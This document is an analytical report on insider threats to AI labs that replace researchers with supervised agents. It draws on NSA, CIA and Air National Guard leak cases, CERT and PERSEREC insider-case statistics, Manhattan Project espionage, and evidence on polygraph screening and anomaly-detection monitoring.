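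The NSA applied the two-person rule better at the entrances to its machine rooms than inside them. Staff followed a consistent process to authorize entry, but in Texas, Utah and North Carolina the auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked. The NSA had no guidance on managing the keys and didn't supervise people and equipment inside the rooms closely enough. If racks are unlocked, one member of a pair can walk to the far end of a large machine room and physically access the servers there alone.

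Two-stage login requires an administrator to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a physical token. This would have made it harder for Snowden to use his colleagues' credentials. The NSA hadn't extended it to all its high-risk administrators, and officials told the auditors they had no formal process for deciding which Tier 2 administrators to include first. The monitoring software also didn't cover some privileged users. In its reply to the audit, the agency didn't commit to covering everyone.

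### A reduction from an unknown starting number

The NSA recorded the cut in privileged users as complete in July 2013, a month after the leaks. The auditors repeatedly asked how many privileged users it had before and after the cut, and how many had lost their privileged access. Officials couldn't document any of these numbers.

In June 2013 the NSA reported a total to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, based on a spreadsheet kept by hand. By the time of the audit, the agency no longer had the spreadsheet. Its deputy chief information officer told the auditors that it had "arbitrarily" taken privileged access away from some users and asked them to explain by email why they should get it back. That process ran until September, two months after the NSA declared the reduction complete. Other privileged users didn't have to reapply.

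Much the same happened with data transfer agents, the staff who may use removable media to move data on and off the agency's systems. The NSA kept its list of these agents by hand too, and the list had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In early 2014 the agency required all of them to reapply. It received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the previous number of agents, and reported a reduction.

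Measuring a cut against a guessed starting number can hide an increase. Suppose an agency guesses that it has 1,000 data transfer agents when it really has 700. Everyone reapplies, and the agency approves 800. It would appear to have cut the number by a fifth when it had actually increased it by a seventh.

The auditors thought the NSA should have used its first reliable count as the starting point for a reduction, but the agency had presented it as evidence that a reduction had already happened. From then on, both numbers rose steadily. Part of the rise in privileged users may only reflect the late registration of people who had held such rights for years. Nobody can tell how large that part is without the original count. Motherboard raised the possibility that an adversary had made the lists unusable to hide who had access, though it had no evidence of this.

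The audit doesn't show whether Alexander's cut happened. System administrators are only some of the people with privileged access, so their number could have fallen while the total rose. But Alexander wanted fewer people to have access to secrets, and judging by the auditors' evidence, the agency can't show that it achieved this.

### The NSA's reply

The agency agreed with all the recommendations. According to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found*, these included better management of the keys to server racks, wider use of two-stage login and automated monitoring of all administrators. But the agency's chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, called the progress since 2013 "a good news story". He wrote that finishing everything by June 2015 hadn't been feasible because the agency's needs changed daily with world events and it was also moving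 to computer systems shared with other intelligence agencies.

The technology directorate also objected to a passage in which the auditors reported that the NSA had cared more about acting than about assessing specific risks. The directorate proposed words such as "tactical" or "sense of urgency", since the agency had been responding to an emergency. The auditors accepted that description but kept the passage, because they thought the NSA should still have had a strategy and a way to measure progress. The agency also pointed out that nobody can eliminate insider risk. The auditors agreed, but said the agency had still not carried out three of the seven measures effectively.

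When the audit became public in 2017, the NSA told FCW's *Watchdog* that it ran "one of the most complicated IT environments in the world". This is a reasonable explanation for slow progress, but not for marking measures as complete when they weren't. Officials admitted that they had sometimes reported a measure complete before writing the internal report on it.

In 2018, the NSA still had not properly implemented two-person access at data centres and equipment rooms, according to a review by its inspector general reported in Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The review also found that the agency had no authoritative inventory of its computer systems, which meant it could not have a full list of the people with privileged access to them.

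### Joshua Schulte at the CIA

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing information about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen the material a year earlier from a network where the agency developed such tools. The report doesn't name the employee, but it became evidence at the trial of Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, according to ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security*. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024 for this and other crimes.

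Users of the network shared administrator-level passwords, so a developer could have an administrator's access, and a count of administrators by job title would have missed that developer. Schulte's lawyers argued that security was so poor that hundreds of employees and contractors might have had access to the same information. Shared passwords make that defence easier, because a log entry shows only that someone who knew the password took the action.

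The CIA also hadn't put most of its sensitive hacking tools in compartments, had no effective controls on removable media and gave users indefinite access to old data. It held frequent security reviews of privileged users on its main office network, but not on development networks like this one. Because the CIA didn't monitor what users did, the task force could say only that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

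The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks didn't have the folder with the final versions of the tools. That folder had better protection and, at several terabytes, was harder to copy.

The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, and the task force admitted that the agency might still not have known if the thief had given the data to a hostile state instead. Schneier wrote in 2013 that the most surprising thing about Snowden was that there hadn't been dozens more like him, and he took this as a sign that organizations are normally good at building security around trusted people. The CIA's experience weakens that argument, because a thief who never publishes anything may never be noticed.

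### Jack Teixeira in the Air National Guard

Jack Teixeira was a junior computer technician at an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He helped maintain a top-secret network that US intelligence agencies share, one of the two from which Snowden had taken documents. Because he could log in to fix the system, he could also read the intelligence on it. From February 2022 he posted secrets to a chat group on Discord, first as rewritten text and later as photographs of documents he had taken home. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. He pleaded guilty and received 15 years in prison.

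The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes a unit where some staff believed that anyone with a clearance and an account could look at whatever they found. The Inspector General thought that technicians need access to the system to maintain it but don't need the intelligence on it. The unit had encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would see why their work mattered.

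On night shifts, Teixeira worked in a crew of three whose main duties were answering the phones and keeping the heating and ventilation running. Crew members could be alone in parts of the building for hours, and nobody monitored what they printed. He took material in small amounts, often by hand, so software that detects bulk downloads would probably have missed him.

Between summer 2022 and January 2023, his colleagues four times caught him reading intelligence or showing knowledge he shouldn't have had. Once they saw him copying something onto a sticky note and told him to shred it, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he shredded it. Supervisors wrote memos and ordered him to stop, but three people who knew they had to give security officials the full details deliberately didn't. Investigators heard that staff feared an overreaction. Proper reports could have shortened the leak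 by several months. His background check had also turned up negative information that didn't disqualify him, but his unit never received it.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people in connection with the Teixeira case (WBUR, *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case*, 2023). The case counts against the argument that having many colleagues makes a lab safer, because Teixeira had plenty of witnesses and they kept what they knew within the unit.

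### What an AI lab can take from this

A lab that wants to claim that automation has reduced access to its secrets needs a dated list, made before agents take over the work, of everyone who can open agent records or give themselves permission to. Software should generate the list from the permission systems, because the NSA lost one handmade list and found another corrupted. The lab should store a copy where its own administrators can't alter it. The list also has to include people who know a shared password. If the 40-project lab believes that only two people can open everything, but five engineers also know an administrator's password, the actual number is seven.

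The count should include machines and whoever controls them. An automated system that moves files for a thousand people needs permission to open those files, and anyone who can quietly change its instructions has as much access as all the administrators it replaced. This may be the biggest gap in Alexander's reasoning, since automation replaces the people who handle data with a small group who control the automation. A lab could require a second person to approve every change to the system's instructions, which would take much less staff time than having two people present for every file transfer.

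The Air Force Inspector General's distinction between maintaining a system and reading its contents applies almost unchanged to AI labs. An infrastructure administrator can replace a failed disk or add storage without knowing what the projects are about. Keeping the encryption keys from administrators, as a commenter on Schneier's essay suggested for the NSA in 2013, would work well for the records of finished projects, which will soon be most of a lab's records. It would work less well for live projects, because a research agent has to read its records to work on them. The machine it runs on therefore holds readable text, which an administrator who controls that machine may be able to copy.

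The NSA's failure is a poor guide to how hard it would be for a smaller organization to count and cut its privileged users, because the NSA was trying to do so across a worldwide network while its work kept changing. A lab with six trusted people could list them in an afternoon, although listing the accounts of thousands of agents would take longer.

The NSA counted 34 of 40 measures as complete, but its failure came to light because Congress could send auditors to check the server racks. Usually nobody has that power over a private lab, so its claims to have reduced access will deserve little trust unless it invites outsiders to test them.

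The law also protects government secrets more strongly than trade secrets. Prosecutors charged Teixeira under the Espionage Act, which covers national defence information, and he got 15 years in prison even though he hadn't sold anything. Ding got one day less than a year for stealing Google's trade secrets. A lab can't rely on the threat of prison as much as the government can, so it has more need to make copying difficult.

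AI companies also can't vet people as governments do. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, and companies can't check applicants against intelligence databases. This may matter less than it seems, since Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all had clearances. Snowden passed a lie-detector test shortly before moving to Hawaii, after an inconclusive first attempt, and the investigators who renewed his clearance in 2011 never spoke to his former supervisors at the CIA. But these cases can't show how often vetting works, because there is no comparable list of the people it kept out.

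## Collections of insider cases: who steals, and how often

Collections of insider cases suggest that companies lose their technical secrets more often to the people who helped create them than to administrators like Snowden and Teixeira, who maintained computers for people who worked with the secrets.

### Engineers who take their own work

CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected records of insider crimes since 2001. By 2011 its database held more than 550 cases, including over 80 thefts of intellectual property (Software Engineering Institute, 2011). *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analyses in detail 48 thefts that were prosecuted in the United States.

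Almost three quarters of the thieves in CERT's cases had authorized access to what they took. In 79 percent of cases they stole from their own area of work, and in 48 percent they had helped to develop the material. None used privileged access. More than half (56 percent) stole within a month of leaving, and 65 percent had already accepted another job or started a competing company. Ding fits this profile, except that he kept copying for a year and a half, while fewer than a third of the thieves in CERT's cases continued for more than a month.

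Moore and colleagues sorted the cases into two patterns. In 27 of them, an "Entitled Independent" worked mostly alone, often felt the product was partly theirs, and took it to a new job or a side business. In the other 21, an "Ambitious Leader" recruited insiders for something larger, such as founding a competitor. About half of these leaders were authorized to see only part of what they wanted. Weeks before leaving the country with a company laptop, one asked her supervisor for a special project with highly sensitive information.

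Because their access was limited, the Ambitious Leaders had to take extra steps, such as recruiting a colleague or asking for a new assignment, and all 21 cases had warning signs beforehand. A supervisor who can already open the records of ten projects doesn't need to take those steps. The lab would lose those chances to notice, and would have to catch a fast theft carried out entirely with authorized access.

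A lab with only four supervisors, though, could review everything a departing supervisor had opened. The review should cover more than the last month before departure, because 29 percent of the thieves had started stealing earlier than that.

### Administrators and sabotage

Sabotage looks quite different from theft. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of CERT and the US Secret Service, examined 49 cases from 1996 to 2002 in which insiders used computers to harm an organization or a person.

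| | Theft of intellectual property (48 cases) | Sabotage (49 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Held technical jobs | 56% | 86% |
| Privileged access | Nobody used it for the theft | 90% received it when hired |
| Had authorized access at the time | Almost 75% | 43% |
| Still worked there at the time | 75% | 41% |
| Usual aim | An advantage in a new job or business | Revenge, at least in part (84%) |

The split between scientists and engineers who steal and administrators who sabotage is only partial. System administrators were the largest group of saboteurs, at 38 percent, but programmers and engineers together made up 35 percent. Nearly two thirds of the sabotaged organizations were in information and telecommunications, which employ many administrators. The thieves also included salespeople, who have little to do with research.

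InformIT's *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* reports that CERT's staff had no case of a system administrator stealing intellectual property, though they warned that some might be doing it without getting caught. Chance could also explain the lack of cases if administrators are a small share of the people with access. If they are 3 percent of that group and steal as often as everyone else, a sample of 48 thefts would include no administrators about 23 percent of the time, and a sample of 80 would include none about 9 percent of the time.

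Companies discovered many of these thefts because customers tipped them off or a new competitor suddenly appeared. In one case, former colleagues saw a slightly modified version of their own software at a trade fair. These methods would miss an administrator who sold files to a foreign intelligence service, because there would be no competing product to notice. CERT also puts national security espionage in a separate category, so its count of zero excludes cases like Snowden's.

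However, some of the difference is probably real. Very few of the thieves in CERT's data stole material to sell it. Most wanted to use it themselves, which is easier for people who understand it. A thief can sell material without understanding it, so if AI secrets attract more buyers than ordinary company secrets do, administrators may make up a larger share of thieves at AI labs than they did in CERT's data.

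Automating the 40-project lab would remove 400 people from the group behind most of the known thefts but leave both administrators in place. It might also make sabotage more likely for a while. A specific event set off 92 percent of the sabotage cases, most often losing a job. Most of the saboteurs had already left their employer before they attacked, and 26 percent of all the attacks succeeded because the employer had never closed the person's access.

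Sabotage could also do more damage in an automated lab than in one where people do the research. If someone deleted a project's records, ten researchers who had worked on it could rebuild much of it from memory. A supervisor who knows the project only in outline couldn't, so an automated lab needs backups that its administrators can't erase.

Colleagues seem to get more warning of sabotage than of theft. In this study, 80 percent of the saboteurs had behaved in ways that worried someone, and coworkers saw the behaviour in 97 percent of those cases, or about 78 percent of all cases. This appears to be the source of the 97 percent that Bunn and Sagan cite for worrying behaviour seen by coworkers, but the figure applies only to saboteurs whose behaviour had worried someone. Employers didn't always ignore the behaviour, which had consequences for 74 percent of the saboteurs who showed it. Only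 23 percent of the thieves had shown signs of dissatisfaction with their jobs. Losing human colleagues may therefore weaken a lab's protection against theft less than its protection against sabotage.

### Americans who spied

The thieves in CERT's collection mostly wanted to get ahead in business. The fullest public collection of people who passed secrets to foreign governments comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre on personnel security. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, based on open sources. Of these, 68 began before 1980, 74 in the 1980s and 67 from 1990 on.

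In the most recent group, 21 percent held a top-secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence, 18 percent an ordinary top-secret clearance and 17 percent a secret one. The other 43 percent held no clearance when they began, up from 18 percent in the first group. Access can still matter in such cases. Of the 62 people without a clearance across all three groups, 21 had an accomplice with access to classified information, and 16 passed on unclassified information.

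Their jobs also became more varied. The share in communications or intelligence work fell from 37 percent in the first group to 18 percent in the last, while scientists and other professionals made up about a quarter of both. Another quarter of the last group, including a truck driver and a pizza parlour clerk, had jobs with no obvious connection to secrets.

Part of this change comes from what counts as a case. Classic espionage, meaning the transfer of controlled national security information to a foreign government, accounted for 94 percent of the first group but 78 percent of the last. The rest includes leaks to the press and breaches of export controls, which prosecutors pursued more often in later years. PERSEREC (2019) then widened its project again, to all publicly known cases of people removing Defense Department resources without permission, so a rising count could reflect a wider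 definition.

At least 12 of the 209 passed on secrets, or tried to, after their access had ended. Ten relied on memory and two had put documents aside. Robert Hoffman, a retired US Navy technician, wrote down submarine secrets from memory for FBI agents he thought were Russians. Russian intelligence paid Harold Nicholson, an imprisoned former CIA officer, $47,000 through his son for what he remembered from about ten years earlier. AI techniques go out of date faster than that, but if a lab replaces 396 researchers with agents, those former employees will still remember what they worked on.

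Motives have shifted too. Money was the only or main motive for 37 percent of the last group, down from 63 percent in the 1980s. Loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive for 35 percent. Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209, and all five began before 1980. A lab should still plan for threats against its staff, but money and loyalty were much more common motives in these cases.

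Of the 66 people in the last group for whom Herbig had recruitment information, 39 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, and friends or relatives recruited 11. In the earlier probability model, ten times the attention from a spy service made each person ten times as likely to be compromised, but attention may do little to create volunteers. If it increases only recruitment by foreign services, which accounted for 24 percent of these cases, each person becomes about 3.2 times as likely to be compromised, which is below the 40-project lab's break-even limit of four.

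This result is fragile because volunteers are easier to catch than recruits, so known cases may understate the share of spies who were recruited. Many volunteers walk into an embassy or answer an undercover FBI agent, whereas recruits have professional help staying hidden. If foreign services actually recruit more than a third of all spies, ten times the attention would push the factor above four, and the smaller staff would lose its advantage.

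### A base rate among people with clearances

Herbig's counts also give a rough base rate. In the last group, 37 people held a clearance when they began spying. They began over a 26-year period, or about 1.4 a year. Herbig gives only broad ranges for how long people spied, but the midpoints of those ranges, with ten years for the longest, give an average of roughly three years. This means about four known spies with clearances were active at any one time.

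Schneier's 2013 figure of up to 4 million people with high-level clearances is a rough denominator. Four known spies among 4 million people is a rate of one in a million. If investigators missed nine out of ten spies, the rate would be one in 100,000.

Dean's starting rate of 0.5 percent for a leading AI lab is 5,000 times the first of these figures. Both could be right, because most people with clearances know nothing that a foreign intelligence service would spend a year trying to get. The clearance figure is best treated as a lower bound for AI labs. A lab that a major power has made a priority should be compared with a smaller group whose knowledge is more valuable, such as the staff of the Manhattan Project.

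### Spies on the Manhattan Project

Dean's rate implies five spies among the project's thousand most important people, but Dean names neither the five nor the thousand. Historians have identified at least seven people on the American side of the project who passed secrets to the Soviet Union:

- at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer
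- elsewhere: the chemist Clarence Hiskey in New York and Chicago, the engineer Russell McNutt, who worked on plans for the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and George Koval, who worked in radiation safety at Oak Ridge and in Dayton, Ohio

An eighth, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, worked on the Allied programme in Canada. The rate depends heavily on who is counted in the denominator, and the staff totals for Los Alamos and the whole project are approximate.

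| Spies counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs alone | The 1,000 most important people | 0.1% |
| The four at Los Alamos | About 2,500 laboratory staff in 1945 | 0.16% |
| All seven, if all were important enough | The 1,000 most important people | 0.7% |
| All seven | About 125,000 workers at the project's peak | 0.006% |

Fuchs clearly belongs among the top thousand, and Hall and Hiskey probably do. The case for a machinist is weaker. Two or three spies in a thousand is 0.2 or 0.3 percent, so Dean's figure is somewhat high if it covers only known spies.

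The number of known spies at Los Alamos has kept growing. Wartime security officers listened to phone calls and read mail there without catching a single spy (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). Officials who wrote the Manhattan Project's internal history in 1944 believed that they had prevented any substantial loss (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). The public learned about Fuchs and Greenglass in 1950, Hall in the 1990s and Seborer in 2019, which brought the count to four. An AI lab that estimated its own base rate from the spies it had caught could underestimate it in the same way.

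The project's security staff also opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). That is over 200 for every spy on the list. Careless talk is much more common than espionage, and a security team can spend most of its time investigating it.

For a lab that a major intelligence service has made a priority, a reasonable estimate is that 0.1 to 1 percent of staff are compromised. The low end counts only Fuchs, and the high end counts all seven known spies plus three who were never found. That means 0.4 to 4 compromised insiders in a staff of 402, and a 0.6 to 6 percent chance of at least one in a staff of six. These figures don't account for extra targeting or better vetting.

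The comparison with the 1940s could overstate or understate today's risk. The Soviet Union was a wartime ally, and many of its sources believed in communism, which probably made recruitment easier than it would be for China today. Managers on the Manhattan Project were also in too much of a hurry to be selective about whom they hired. But a stolen AI technique might bring much more money than anyone could have offered a physicist in 1944.

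### Fuchs and the compartments

These seven spies did very unequal damage, which a base rate doesn't measure. The Manhattan Project pioneered compartments, which probably limited what several of the spies could give away. Seborer may have known something about how the bomb was put together and the general idea of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sets off a nuclear chain reaction. Los Alamos National Laboratory judges that Fuchs's knowledge would have far exceeded Seborer's.

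Fuchs had worked on uranium enrichment in New York before moving to Los Alamos. There he joined the theoretical physics division, which did calculations for other parts of the laboratory. He played a major role in developing the implosion bomb and wrote reports with the head of his division, Hans Bethe. Keeping the divisions separate gave little protection against him because his job was to solve problems for several of them.

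A supervisor of ten agent projects is in a position more like Fuchs's than Seborer's, especially if the supervisor compares results across projects, as a good one should. A lab with four supervisors could have fewer spies than one with 400 researchers and still have a worse outcome, if the supervisor who turns is the one everyone goes to for advice.

The Soviets also received the design of the implosion bomb from two spies and copied it for their first nuclear test, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. A second copy lets the buyer check that the first is genuine, which is valuable to a government about to spend a fortune building the bomb. The buyer of a training recipe could check it more cheaply with a small test run, but would still need a second source to check anything that works only at full scale. The earlier model leaves out the value of a second copy, because it counts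 a second traitor with access to the same files as adding nothing to the loss.

### Newer collections, and a job that none of them covers

These collections are old. CERT's sabotage cases end in 2002, its study of theft appeared in 2011, and Herbig's cases stop in 2015. Herbig also included only American citizens, so someone like Alfozan, a Saudi national, wouldn't appear even if convicted of spying. ClearanceJobs' *Espionage in 2025 Wasn't Cold War Theater* (2026) describes more recent tactics, such as Chinese approaches to clearance holders on LinkedIn and North Koreans who disguise themselves to get remote IT jobs at US companies. But it is a trade publication's review of the year's cases, and can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur.

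MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit that does research for the government, offers a curated database of known espionage and leak cases. It also offers a method for rating the risk of positions and roles rather than the people in them. The method would suit an AI lab, which could rate the job of supervising ten agent projects before choosing anyone to do it.

No public dataset covers people who supervise AI agents, because the job is too new. The closest substitutes are cases of engineers who stole their own team's work and administrators who had wide access, but a supervisor has some of the engineer's knowledge and some of the administrator's access. To fill this gap, labs would have to report how much each thief could access, how much of the stolen work the thief understood, and how many people in the same job did not steal. CERT and PERSEREC collected little data on the last of these, and without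 it nobody can tell whether supervisors steal more often than the researchers they replace.

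## Tests of vetting and monitoring: what closer checks on fewer people achieve

Closer checks on a small staff are worth having only if they stop enough of the extra compromised insiders that closer targeting produces. At the 40-project lab, they would have to keep the rise in each person's risk below fourfold. Whether vetting and monitoring can do this depends on how often they catch a compromised insider and how often they wrongly flag a loyal one, and few checks have figures for either rate.

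### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph, or lie detector, is an exception. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and researchers have studied it for almost a century. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence on using it to screen staff, particularly at the US Department of Energy's laboratories. In one of the review's examples, ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and an examiner can set the test either to catch most of the spies or to spare most of the loyal staff.

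| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means the test would rate a spy as more deceptive than a loyal employee nine times out of ten. The Council thought no one should expect a real polygraph to be this accurate. Its accuracy estimates came from 57 studies, all of which tested lies about a specific incident, typically a mock crime in which the liar had little to lose. Only four came close to simulating employee screening.

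Screening is harder because the questions are vaguer. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but an employee who once talked too freely at a conference may not know how to answer when asked if they have ever revealed secrets to an unauthorized person. A trained spy may also be able to control the responses that the machine measures.

The polygraph can still be useful if people believe it works, since that belief may deter some spies and frighten others into confessing. But the National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with an inert machine they think is one. It also warned that security officials who trust the test too much may relax their other precautions.

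### The same test on 100 supervisors

In the Council's example, screening catches 80 percent of spies and flags 16 percent of loyal people. The table applies these figures to staffs of different sizes, first at Dean's starting rate of 0.5 percent and then at ten times that rate to represent heavy targeting.

| | 10,000 people, 0.1% compromised | 1,000 people, 0.5% | 100 people, 0.5% | 100 people, 5% |
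|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected compromised insiders | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Compromised insiders who fail | 8 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Loyal people who fail | 1,598 | 159 | 16 | 15 |
| Chance that someone who fails is compromised | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 21% |

Shrinking the staff from 1,000 to 100 leaves the bottom row at 2.5 percent, because that figure depends only on the test's error rates and the share of staff who are spies. A failed test is more likely to indicate a spy in the last column only because that share is higher there.

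With the smaller staff, the number of people to investigate is manageable. Even at $40,000 each, ten times Schneier's figure for a top-secret clearance, following up all 16 loyal people would cost $640,000, compared with about $6.4 million for 159. With the same budget, investigators could spend about ten times as long on each of the 16 as on each of the 159.

A doctor whose patient fails a cheap screening test can often order a more accurate one, but the Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Repeating the polygraph would help if its errors were random. A lab that investigated only people who failed twice would flag two or three loyal supervisors instead of 16, and someone who failed both tests would have about an 11 percent chance of being compromised, but the lab's chance of catching a spy would drop from 80 to 64 percent. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because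 someone whom the questions make nervous the first time is likely to be nervous the second time too.

The quality of the investigation therefore matters about as much as the test. If investigators recognized every spy who failed the test, one in five of all spies would still get through, and the 40-project lab could withstand targeting that made each person up to 20 times as likely to turn. If they recognized only half of those who failed, three in five would get through, and the limit would fall to less than seven times. Both limits are optimistic because they rely on the 80 percent detection rate.

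Failed results are harder to act on in very small groups. Even if all six members of a staff are loyal, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one fails. Suspending that person would remove a sixth of the people who keep the lab running, so managers would be under pressure to explain the result away.

In 2006 and 2007, the Energy Department cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the sensitive setting in the Council's example, this would reduce the number of loyal people who fail from about 3,200 to about 360, but it would not help the examiner tell them apart from a spy.

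### Software that looks for unusual behaviour

Monitoring software records when people log in, what they open, copy and print, and where they send it. It uses these records to estimate what is normal for each person and for others in the same job. It then scores each person's day by how unusual it was, and an analyst reviews the days with the highest scores.

One of the more realistic tests used records from a real company. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that analysed about 5.5 million actions a day by about 5,500 people. A separate team added staged thefts and other insider crimes to these records. The best accuracy index was 0.979, and staged crimes were 65 times as frequent in the 50 most suspicious days as in a random selection.

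If the scores follow bell curves, an index of 0.979 means the software can catch 80 percent of bad days while flagging about 2 percent of innocent ones. This is far better than the polygraph, but the software scores every person every day, so it would raise about 115 false alarms a day for 5,500 people, two a day for 100 supervisors, and one every eight working days for a staff of six.

One analyst could look into every alarm about six people and have most of the week free. But most alarms would still be false. Suppose one of 100 supervisors steals records on ten days in a year. The software would flag about eight of those days, along with about 525 innocent ones, so 1.5 percent of its alarms would be real.

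Many other tests use entirely synthetic data. CERT, whose insider cases supplied much of the evidence on theft and sabotage, also publishes simulated computer logs for researchers. In *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, Tuor and colleagues (2017) used a version with 4,000 invented employees. Their model scored the malicious events as more anomalous, on average, than 95.5 percent of the activity. At that rate, an analyst would have to check roughly 180 people a day, or 4.5 percent of the employees, to reach a malicious event with an average score.

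Simulated employees probably make detection look easier than it is. Real people work strange hours because a child is ill, or download a whole folder before a flight. A simulated thief also follows a script, written by someone with a fixed idea of what theft looks like. That script may not include pasting documents into a notes app, which is how Ding got past Google's software. Neither test covered people who supervise AI agents.

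### When reading everything is the job

A researcher on one project who suddenly opens files from nine others stands out to monitoring software. A supervisor of ten projects opens files from all of them every week, so the software would learn that wide reading is normal for a supervisor. A supervisor who began stealing could then copy from those ten projects without changing the pattern much. Snowden had the same advantage, because moving large numbers of files was part of his job.

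Comparing supervisors with each other doesn't help much either. A lab with 400 researchers can look at the most unusual 1 percent, or four people, but among four supervisors one is always the most unusual, perhaps for an innocent reason such as a project that is about to finish. The supervisors' work may also differ so much that there is no normal amount of reading to compare them with.

A small lab can replace some of this statistical comparison with conversation. A security officer can learn what each of six people is working on and ask why someone opened an old project on a Sunday, which nobody could do for 402 people. The lab could also require supervisors to give a reason before opening anything outside their own portfolio. A good liar will have a reason ready, but the lab can check it against what the supervisor does next.

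Research agents make theft harder to detect. When a supervisor has an agent summarize all ten projects, the agent may open 3,000 files under its own account, while the supervisor opens only the summary. Software monitoring the supervisor's account records one opened file, and the agent's activity looks like ordinary research.

The lab could count every file an agent opens toward the total of the person who instructed it, and keep a record of the instruction and the answer. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends logging the inputs and outputs of internal models because a model can generate controlled information that was never in a file. Other industries protect controlled technology by recording who opened which file, which would not capture that information.

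Even with these logs, it is hard to tell a thief from an honest supervisor preparing for a planning meeting, because both would make the same request. The clearest difference comes later, if the thief takes the summary out of the building, and a ten-page summary is short enough to photograph with a phone. Decoys also become less useful. Security teams sometimes plant a fake file that nobody has a reason to open, so that anyone who opens it comes under suspicion. An agent told to search everything would open it even when working for a loyal supervisor.

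A lab could measure how well its monitoring works by asking a trusted supervisor to attempt a theft, without telling the analysts when. It would need dozens of attempts, using different methods, to get a useful estimate of the detection rate. It would also have to count the false alarms in the same period, because a system that flags everybody would catch every attempt.

### Checks that continue after hiring

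Since most known insiders turned after they joined, a lab has to keep checking people after it hires them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed plan for this at an AI company. It is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that worked with security engineers from AI labs. The plan sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. A lab would rescreen people at the lowest level every 18 months and those at the highest every 13 months, and would check anyone again before they moved to a more sensitive job. Between screenings, monitoring would range from periodic criminal record checks and account audits to close observation of what people do on the most sensitive systems.

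If someone becomes disloyal at a random moment, the next screening is on average nine months away at the lowest level and six and a half at the highest. Screening at intervals five months shorter therefore gives about two and a half months' earlier warning. A supervisor with an AI agent could gather everything worth taking in an afternoon, so rescreening protects mainly against insiders who keep stealing for years.

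Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If a test flags 16 percent of loyal people each time and its errors are independent, a loyal supervisor has a 58 percent chance of failing at least once in five tests. A lab that permanently distrusted anyone who failed once would gradually lose most of its loyal staff.

Support with money, health and family trouble is supposed to reduce the number of people who turn to theft, spying or sabotage. The case collections give some reason to expect this to work, since job losses often set off sabotage and money was a common motive for spying. But few of the thieves in CERT's cases had seemed unhappy at work, so support probably prevents more sabotage than theft. AI researchers are also well paid, which makes them less likely than most people to sell secrets to pay off debts.

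Support may matter most for people under threat. An employee whose parent abroad is threatened needs someone to call who won't start by suspending the employee's account. If the same office helps people in debt and records debt as a security risk, staff will tend to hide their problems from it. Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet about him partly because they feared an overreaction.

None of this is proof, and Martin and Mercer call personnel security immature and somewhat neglected compared with cyber security. Part of the reason is that betrayal is rare. Researchers would need about 9,400 people in a support programme and 9,400 outside it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the programme halved the share of staff who betray their employer in a year, from 0.5 to 0.25 percent. They would also have to find out who had done so. A lab with 100 supervisors could run its programme for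 decades without learning whether it worked.

### What a private employer cannot do

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private US companies from using lie detectors to screen staff or applicants. The government is free to use them, and employees of its contractors often have to go through government screening, as IT World Canada noted in a report on the Council's review. A private company can still ask an employee to take a polygraph when investigating a specific loss, if the employee had access to what went missing and the company reasonably suspects them. It can't dismiss the employee on the result alone.

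The law therefore bars labs from using the polygraph where the evidence for it is weakest, and allows it in conditions closer to those researchers have tested, so labs probably lose less from the ban than it might seem.

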